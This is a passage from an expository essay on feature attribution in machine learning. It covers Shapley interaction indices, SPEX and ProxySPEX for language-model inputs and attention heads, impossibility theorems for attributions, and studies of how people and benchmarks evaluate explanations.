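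The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined for groups of any size in 1999, does not satisfy efficiency. It instead follows a recursive rule, in which the interaction between features 1 and 2 is feature 1's Shapley value when feature 2 is always present, minus its Shapley value when feature 2 is always absent. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), this is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. But the index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features, so it gives 0.375 for each feature and 0.25 for their interaction. These add up to 1 instead of 0.75, because the interaction is counted twice, once on its own and once split between the two features.

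*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores efficiency but gives up the recursive rule. In this index, a group of features smaller than the chosen order gets only its own dividend. A group whose size equals the order also gets an equal share of each larger interaction that contains it. At order 2, the index for x₁ × x₂ gives 0.25 to each feature and 0.25 to the pair, which add up to 0.75. For g, it gives 0.375 to each feature and 0 to the pair, so a reader can now tell the two models apart.

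Faith-Shap (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) also keeps efficiency and gives up the recursive rule. It extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP, with the same coalition weights, by fitting a number for each group of features up to the chosen order. To get the best fit, it drops Dhamdhere and colleagues' requirement that smaller groups get no share of larger interactions. With two features, an order-2 fit is exact, so Faith-Shap also gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25.

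The indices disagree when an interaction involves more players than the largest group they score. Suppose three people earn 1 each alone, 2 as any pair and 15 as a trio. Each person's dividend is 1, each pair's is 0, and the trio's is 12.

| Method | Each person | Each pair | Sum of all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 5 | – | 15 |
| Shapley interaction index, order 2 | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
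| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1 | 6 | 15 |

None of the order-2 reports shows that a pair earns no more than its two members earn separately. A pair actually earns 2, but adding the Shapley–Taylor terms gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and Faith-Shap gives 4. Faith-Shap is closer for pairs, but it estimates that a person working alone loses 1, when that person actually earns 1.

SHAP's developers make the Shapley interaction index add up by subtracting half of each pair's number from each of its two members. In this example, that gives the same −1 and 6 as Faith-Shap. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that this adjustment can give a negative separate effect to a feature that only ever raises the output. The objection also applies to Faith-Shap here, although Faith-Shap fits the coalitions better than their own index does.

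Tsai and colleagues describe a game in which the indices disagree even about the sign of an interaction. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each worker adds 1 to the earnings, but each pair reduces them by 0.1 because the two may not cooperate. For every pair, Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Tsai and colleagues prefer the negative number because each extra worker adds less than the one before. But the right sign depends on which situation one has in mind. Two people who start the task together gain 1.9 that neither could earn alone, while two who join an existing group of at least two lose 0.1 through friction with each other.

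### How fast the report grows

The number of possible terms rises quickly with the order.

| Features | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 4,525 | about 1.07 billion |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The number of model runs also grows. Tsai and colleagues estimated the interactions between pairs of words in film reviews shortened to 15 words. To reach the same accuracy, Faith-Shap needed about 890 runs of the model, Shapley–Taylor about 2,800 and the Shapley interaction index about 4,000. They found an interaction between "never" and "forgot" in a review by someone who "never forgot" a film. Each word on its own counted against the film, but the pair counted strongly in its favour.

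Interactions among many features are also hard to measure accurately, because their dividends add and subtract many values of v, each with its own error. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover interactions from checkerboard patterns in three and seven dimensions, using up to a million samples to estimate each value of v. They could measure the three-way interaction precisely but only detect the seven-way one, and with too few samples the estimates showed nonexistent interactions among fewer features.

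### Interactions among a language model's inputs

A 300-word film review has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million groups of three, too many for any method to test on a large model. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter. It replaces sets of words with a placeholder and records how the model's output changes. It chooses the sets using error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, so it can identify the large interactions without checking each one. It handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for methods that list every interaction.

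In one example, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. They asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, whether it was true that one shouldn't pull the lever. It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP assigned the most blame to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", so Kang and colleagues suggested that the model had learned the original puzzle too well. This is plausible, and one could test it by describing the same situation without those words.

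SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by about a factor of ten by using a further pattern. Removing one member from a large interaction usually leaves a smaller group that is also a large interaction. In 20 examples each from film reviews and captioned images, this was true of more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from the largest interactions. Models made of decision trees learn this kind of structure easily, because each split builds on earlier ones. ProxySPEX therefore hides random sets of inputs, trains a tree model to predict the language model's output from what is left, and reads the interactions off the trees.

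Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two sets of reading questions and images with captions. For the reading questions, v(S) measured how readily the model would still produce its original answer. They scored each method by how well its terms predicted the output for 1,000 new random sets of hidden inputs. On average, ProxySPEX did about 15% to 25% better than a lasso without interactions, and the lasso stopped improving as the number of runs grew. For the reviews and captions, about 200 terms were enough to match the full tree model. Hiding the inputs that ProxySPEX ranked as most influential changed the output more than hiding those the lasso ranked highest.

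These results are good evidence that interactions matter for such models, but the score needs careful interpretation. A random set hides about half the words on average, so the score measures how the model responds to badly damaged text, which may be rare in normal use. Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP's attributions scored below 0 in the earlier tests, worse than always guessing the average output. This may be partly because the Shapley weights are largest for coalitions with nearly all or nearly none of the features, while the score mostly tests those in between. The amount of computation is also still a problem. A 300-word review took between about 5,000 and 20,000 model runs in these tests, and all the models were small.

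### When the players are parts of the network

The same formula applies when the players are internal units of a network instead of its inputs. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between positions in a text. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They studied three layers at a time, or 96 players, and switched off random sets of heads by setting their outputs to zero. The value v(S) was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history with only the heads in S active in those layers.

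They estimated the interactions from 5,000 random sets and used them to decide which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by the lasso or by taking the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. This held for early, middle and late layers. Interactions made up more of the measured effects in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

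A head is only on or off, so leaving one out makes v(S) describe a damaged network rather than a forecast made without knowing a value such as an applicant's income. The analyst must still choose what replaces the head's output, such as zero or its average. Setting many heads to zero may also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, much as leaving out features can make a model score an impossible applicant.

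The set-up may have created some of the interactions within layers. After switching off heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining ones in the same layer to compensate. Each head's effect therefore depended on how many others in its layer were on, even if the heads did not otherwise interact. This doesn't obviously explain why the interactions grew in later layers.

Here v(S) also covers many questions, so the results show which heads depend on each other for the model's performance on a task, not for a single answer. Butler and colleagues present this as a step before finding out how the network computes its answers, the kind of mechanism that the second stage of Salmon's later account requires.

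### When does a report become the function itself?

At the highest order, every group of features has its own dividend, so no dividend has to be split among features. The dividends for one input then determine every v(S) for that input. With yes-or-no features, they are sometimes enough to recover the model itself. For x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), v(1) = 0.5 is the average of f(1, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0), so f(1, 0) must be 0, and the other outputs follow in the same way. In general, recovering the model requires knowing how each dividend changes with the values of its features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the dividends, as functions of those values, add up to f at every input.

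Under the interventional rule, a report can reproduce f without going to the highest order, as long as its order is at least the size of the largest interaction in the model. An additive model with thirty features needs only order 1, so its thirty attribution curves and the baseline together give the whole model. The model x₁ × x₂ needs order 2. Below the required order, different models can give the same report. In the three-person example, the order-2 Shapley–Taylor report would be the same if each pair actually earned 4 extra and the trio added nothing more.

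A high-order report can still be short. For example, a model might return 1 when an odd number of its three independent binary features are 1, with each feature equal to 1 half the time. At (1, 1, 1), its only dividend apart from the baseline is 0.5 for the whole trio, so an order-3 report needs just that one number. The order-2 Shapley–Taylor report has three numbers, 1/6 for each pair, and they suggest pairwise interactions that don't exist. ProxySPEX could also have trouble with a model like this, because the model's large interaction doesn't come with smaller ones. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their tree models did badly on such functions.

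Some models with many interactions are easy to describe without listing them. Bordt and von Luxburg measured very high degrees of interaction in a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier finds the training cases most similar to a new one and uses their labels to make its prediction, and that description explains the method better than a list of its interactions would.

A user who doesn't know the required order can check how well the terms reproduce v for coalitions other than the empty and full ones. For g at (1, 1), the baseline plus one attribution is 0.625, which equals v(1). For x₁ × x₂, the sum is also 0.625, but v(1) is 0.5. Reporting this error of 0.125 with the two attributions would show that the attributions contain shares of an interaction.

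## What can a user infer about a model from its attributions?

The model x₁ × x₂ and its additive twin have the same attributions at (1, 1) but respond differently when x₂ changes to 0. People who ask for an explanation often want to know how a prediction would respond to such a change. An applicant may wonder whether a higher income would have improved her score, and an engineer may wonder whether an X-ray classifier would give the same answer without the hospital's watermark. On Woodward's account, an explanation has to answer such questions.

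To test whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior, researchers can show them an input, the model's output and a changed input, and ask what the model will return for the changed one. They then add the explanation and ask again. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design for models that answer questions about a text, so that any improvement in the second round comes from the explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) gives people two related tasks. They first predict a model's output from feature weights or rules, and then look for a small change to one feature that would alter the output. The study replaces labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people can't rely on what they already know.

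### Same attribution, opposite effects

Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's income rank, which runs evenly from 0 for the poorest applicant to 1 for the richest. An applicant has a rank of 0.75. Compare three models:

- Model A returns the rank itself.
- Model B returns 0 up to a rank of 0.25, rises steadily to 1 at a rank of 0.5, and then falls steadily to 0.5 at a rank of 1.
- Model C returns 1 up to a rank of 0.4, falls steadily to 0.5 at a rank of 0.5, and returns the rank itself after that.

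| Model | Prediction at 0.75 | Average prediction | Attribution of income | Effect of raising the rank to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Models A and B give income the same attribution, but a raise would change their predictions in opposite directions. A raise would change the predictions of A and C in the same way, even though their attributions for income have opposite signs. The attribution depends on the model's average prediction, and therefore on its predictions for applicants who are much poorer than this one.

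In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that such models can be constructed for a wide range of questions. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete (their word for efficient) and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Interventional Shapley values meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference case to the case at hand. Observational Shapley values aren't linear in this sense when features are correlated, since in the earlier example they give credit to the copy that the model doesn't read. The theorems therefore don't cover them in general, but the table above does, because the two rules agree when there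 is only one feature.

The theorems also need two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some cases outside the range of values the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour the user has in mind near the applicant, the class of possible models includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption. One can then keep a model fixed near the applicant and change it elsewhere until the attribution reaches any chosen value, as with models B and C.

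### In what sense is the user guessing?

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that a small raise would increase the score and that it would decrease it. The user follows some rule that turns the attributions into a choice, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. The rule's specificity is the probability that it correctly accepts the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is the corresponding worst-case probability for the second hypothesis. The main theorem is that, for any rule based on the attributions,

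specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin is right half the time, whether raising the feature helps or hurts. Always answering "increase" is right every time raising it helps and wrong every time raising it hurts. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model in which raising the feature helps, there must be a model in which raising it hurts and the rule is right at most 10% of the time.

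The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class. It doesn't imply that the user will be wrong half the time about the models that training produces, which may be much better behaved than B and C.

Bilodeau and colleagues study how often an attribution's sign is misleading, using functions of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. For suitable distributions of the feature, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, suppose n is 2, the feature averages 0 and its square averages 0.75. The slope at x = 1 is then 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. For about 31% of the functions, a is between 0.5 and 4, so the output rises with the feature at x = 1 but the attribution is negative.

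### Tests on trained networks

The experiments used five tabular data sets (wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image data sets. For each data set, the team trained ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting points, and computed attributions for 20 test cases. They found the right answers by running each network on 20 copies of a case, with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

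One task was to say whether raising a feature would give a higher output than lowering it. The other was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, which an engineer looking for a watermark would want to know. The results plot correct detections against false alarms at 40 thresholds. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's slope near the case did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

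These results may depend on the particular rule the experiment used for each task. In the first task, a larger attribution counted as a reason to raise the feature. This rule fails even for model A. At a rank of 0.25, income gets an attribution of −0.25, yet raising income would still increase the score. The attribution is negative only because the applicant's income is below average. A user who knows this could divide the attribution by the income's difference from the average, which gives −0.25/−0.25 = 1, the correct slope.

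The same fault may explain why Integrated Gradients did better when its reference case had the lowest value of every feature than when it had the average values. No case lies below the minimum, so with that reference no attribution is negative if the model's output rises with every feature. The second task used only the size of the attribution, which has a related problem, because in a linear model a feature at its average value gets an attribution of zero however strongly the model responds to it.

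The experiments are therefore good evidence against using an attribution to decide which way to move a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses attributions this way. The experiments are weaker evidence about a user who combines each attribution with the feature's value and average. The theorem also covers this user, but only in the worst case.

### Asking the model directly

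Despite the theorems, a user can still learn how a model behaves in several ways. If the user knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from its average gives the exact coefficient. If the model is smooth, its slope at a given input is enough to predict the effect of a very small change to that input. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see how the output changes.

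Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs the last approach needs. Suppose that the output can change by at most L times the change in a feature, and that the user wants to know whether it moves by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. If it does, there must be a stretch of about 2ε/L on which the output differs from its starting value. One run at a random point finds this stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and n runs find it with probability

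1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run succeeds with probability 0.4, so five runs detect the change 92% of the time. If ten features can change together, each run succeeds with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and the user needs roughly 20,000 runs. Direct testing takes very few runs for one feature at a time but soon becomes impractical for combinations.

Attributions also take a lot of computation. For each case in table form, the team estimated SHAP from 500 sampled coalitions and 100 background cases, which comes to 50,000 combinations. Finding the right answers for ten features by direct testing took 200 runs. If a user wants to know how the output responds to each feature near one case, attributions take more computation than direct tests and give a less reliable answer. Direct tests don't answer the separate question of how the case differs from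 the average one.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, study how much one can learn from runs with some features hidden, as in Kernel SHAP. They treat the explanation as a message and each run as one use of a noisy channel, which can carry only a limited amount of information. Picking out the five important features among 100 means choosing one of about 75 million sets, which takes 26 bits. If each run supplied half a bit, even a perfect method would need more than 50 runs. In their experiments, the standard estimators sometimes failed even with enough runs for reliable recovery to be possible in principle. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems assume exact attributions, so estimation is an additional source of error.

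### When does an explanation narrow down the model?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether a user can learn anything substantial about a model from its attributions. This is broader than testing whether the attributions answer one particular question about the model.

They start with the class of models that the user considers possible. The prediction rules out some of these, and the explanation rules out more. An explanation is informative if the set of models that remains is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone. They measure complexity as Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of models can match random labels. To measure it, one picks random cases, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the model in the set that fits the labels best. A set that can fit any labels has high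 complexity, while a set with only one model has zero complexity because its matches and mismatches cancel out on average.

By this standard, interventional Shapley values aren't informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Apart from the baseline, the attributions for a case depend only on the model's predictions for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with it. If the features are continuous, other cases almost never share one. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any labels on the other cases by putting them in tiny leaves that exclude the inputs the attributions depend on.

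The same is true of additive models whose curves are trees of any depth. This is more surprising, because each attribution in an additive model is exactly the height of the feature's curve above its average. But an attribution gives only one point on the curve, and without a limit on how sharply the curve can change, a user can't infer the height of nearby points from it.

Shapley values become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree with eight leaves may need all of them to fit the random labels, which leaves it little freedom to produce the right average prediction. The result covers single trees, not the large collections of trees in common use.

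Anyone who has a prediction and its attributions can subtract the sum of the attributions from the prediction to get the model's average prediction, which is a fact about the model. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, without some assurance that the model is simple or the explanation stable, one can't deduce "any tangible information" from explanations of this kind. Under their definition, the average isn't informative for deep trees because deep trees with that average can still fit any labels. Their positive results are also weaker than they seem, since any reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small. They describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

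### Reading a plot of many attributions

A year later, much of the same team proved that Shapley values are informative if they come with a guarantee that the values barely change within a stated region around the case (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). The region must contain some share of the population, and the permitted change must be small enough.

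Even stable attributions can mislead users about how changing a feature would affect a prediction. In one example, a model predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient's age gets an attribution of −0.22. For most patients of about that age, the attribution is between −0.3 and −0.1, while for a 53-year-old it is about zero. A doctor looking at a plot of these attributions would naturally conclude that the patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. In another example, however, age's attributions rose with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, but raising only that patient's age lowered the prediction.

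A feature's attribution can rise while the prediction falls, because the Shapley formula splits interactions between features. Suppose ten more years would add 0.03 to the predicted risk through age's separate effect and subtract 0.04 through an interaction with chest pain during exercise. Each feature gets half of the interaction, so age's attribution rises by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 and chest pain's falls by 0.02. The prediction falls by 0.01, but the plot for age shows only the rise in age's attribution.

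In an additive model, the plot shows exactly how the prediction changes. Günther and colleagues extend this to models that are nearly additive within a region. If each of the d attributions has a variance of at most ε when its own feature is fixed, some additive model matches the real one with an average squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and a variance of 0.0001 for each, the limit is 0.01, or a typical error of up to 0.1 in the prediction. That is a loose limit for a predicted probability, but the actual error may be much smaller.

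They propose that whoever provides the model should supply an "explanation card" with the plot. The provider changes the age entered in the model for the patient and for similar patients, then draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as two lines around the plot. If the lines are far apart, the card includes a warning to the doctor not to read the plot as the effect of age. This is a sensible safeguard, but the lines come from running the model on changed inputs, and they are more useful than the attributions to a doctor who wants to know what the model would predict at age 53.

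### What people do with attributions

People may infer more or less from attributions than the mathematics supports. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), an early study of data scientists using SHAP and a tool for additive models, observed 11 of them at work and surveyed 197. Jude (2020), in a summary with the same title, reports that the data scientists tended to trust both tools too much. They build models for a living, so the problem wasn't a lack of technical training.

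*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tests whether attributions improve decisions. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from one company's real transactions and from four public data sets, which covered maternal health, income and two kinds of credit. Participants saw the model's score, either with no explanation or with a bar chart of attributions and a short verbal summary. They judged whether each case was risky, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The attributions came from eight value functions, shown in random order, and the display was otherwise the same.

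The table gives some of the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and average among the explanations for clarity.

| Unknown features filled in from | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference case of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| A reference case of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| The whole population (interventional) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
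| The population, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Similar cases (observational) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

None of the eight reliably changed accuracy, but several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that attributions may therefore encourage people to rely on a model without making better decisions.

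The finding about accuracy is less precise than it sounds. If analysts are right 80% of the time without an explanation, the odds ratio of 1.19 for the most accurate version, given its standard error, is compatible with accuracy from about 77% to 87%. The study rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. Participants also didn't have to predict how the model would respond to a change, so they might have understood the model better without judging the cases better.

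The finding about confidence is more worrying than Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest. To produce attributions quickly, they trained networks to imitate a slower calculation. The network's top feature matched the slower calculation's only 63% of the time on average for the observational version, and 53% for altered cases. These two imitations were the least accurate by this measure, and they raised confidence the most.

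*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also used the change-the-input test, but with an automated judge in place of people. The judge was given a forecasting model's features and their SHAP values, and had to predict whether the output would be higher, lower or similar after changes to the three most influential features. It was right 53.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%, because that was the correct answer in 28 of the 60 cases. Adding a written explanation raised the judge's score to 57.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. The judge was never tested without SHAP values, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

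### Benchmarks that delete features

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often compare attribution methods with automatic tests of "faithfulness". In one common test, they delete features in order, starting with those that have the largest attributions, and record how quickly the model's output or certainty changes. They count a fast change as evidence that the method found the features the model relies on.

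But the test needs a rule for filling in the deleted features, just as the attribution method does. If the two rules are the same, the method has an advantage. For example, suppose a model returns 2a + b, and the input has a = 1 and b = 3. The average of a is 0 and that of b is 2.5.

| | Feature a | Feature b |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution with zeros as the reference | 2 | 3 |
| Fall in output when the test sets the feature to zero | 2 | 3 |
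| Attribution with averages as the reference | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output when the test sets the feature to its average | 2 | 0.5 |

The first method ranks b highest and scores best on the test that uses zeros, while the second ranks a highest and scores best on the test that uses averages. Neither result shows which reference a user should care about. The loan study by Chen and colleagues had the same problem, because replacing features with their averages favoured the interventional ranking from the start.

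In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the zero reference had the best average deletion score, 0.11 (lower is better), while the other seven references scored between 0.15 and 0.20. Yet people rated its attributions the most confusing. Across individual cases, none of the automatic measures was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. Confidence tended to be lower when attributions were concentrated on a few features, though designers often assume such attributions are easier to understand. These results are a good reason not to use such scores to predict what people will find clear, but they don't show that the scores fail to measure faithfulness, since a clear explanation can be wrong.

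*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) is designed to test the connection more directly. Participants see curves with highlighted regions and learn to predict how an AI classifies them. The highlighted regions overlap with the decisive part of the curve by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers control which part is decisive, so they know how correct an explanation is without deleting anything.

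### Attributions as leads

Defenders of SHAP can accept these results and say that attributions are for screening, debugging and suggesting hypotheses. A hypothesis only has to be worth testing, and anyone with access to the model can check a claim about one feature in a few runs. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this use, because a method that isn't guaranteed to work for every model may still be right more often than chance about ordinary ones.

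The simulated gene study by Chen and colleagues supports this defence, since attributions identified the true genes better than chance. But the simulated drug response was a simple sum, and attributions work best in such cases.

The evidence on debugging is less encouraging. A typical debugging task is to look for features that a model shouldn't respond to, and in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, SHAP did little better than guessing at this. Günther and colleagues point out that their negative results apply to an honest developer inspecting her own model as much as to a company trying to hide something.

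Using attributions to form hypotheses about the world raises further difficulties. *Signal or noise?* examines attribution maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points were all accurate, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Each map may describe its own network correctly, but a researcher who trained only one network could easily follow up a region that another would not have used. Training several networks and keeping only the regions that all their maps highlight would be a simple precaution.

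An attribution can also be right about the model and still point a researcher to a feature unrelated to the outcome. Suppose one sensor records a patient's signal plus electrical noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. If both readings average zero and a patient's readings are 3 and 1, the model returns 2, and the second sensor gets an attribution of −1. The model uses the second reading, but that reading has no connection with the patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressors and lists Shapley values among the many methods that credit them. It also lists deletion tests. Setting the second reading to its average changes the output from 2 to 3, so a researcher who checked the attribution with a deletion test would credit the second sensor again.

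Researchers could fairly test whether attributions help engineers find a model's faults by giving two groups of engineers the same faulty models and the same computing time, but giving attributions to only one group. They would then count the faults each group found.
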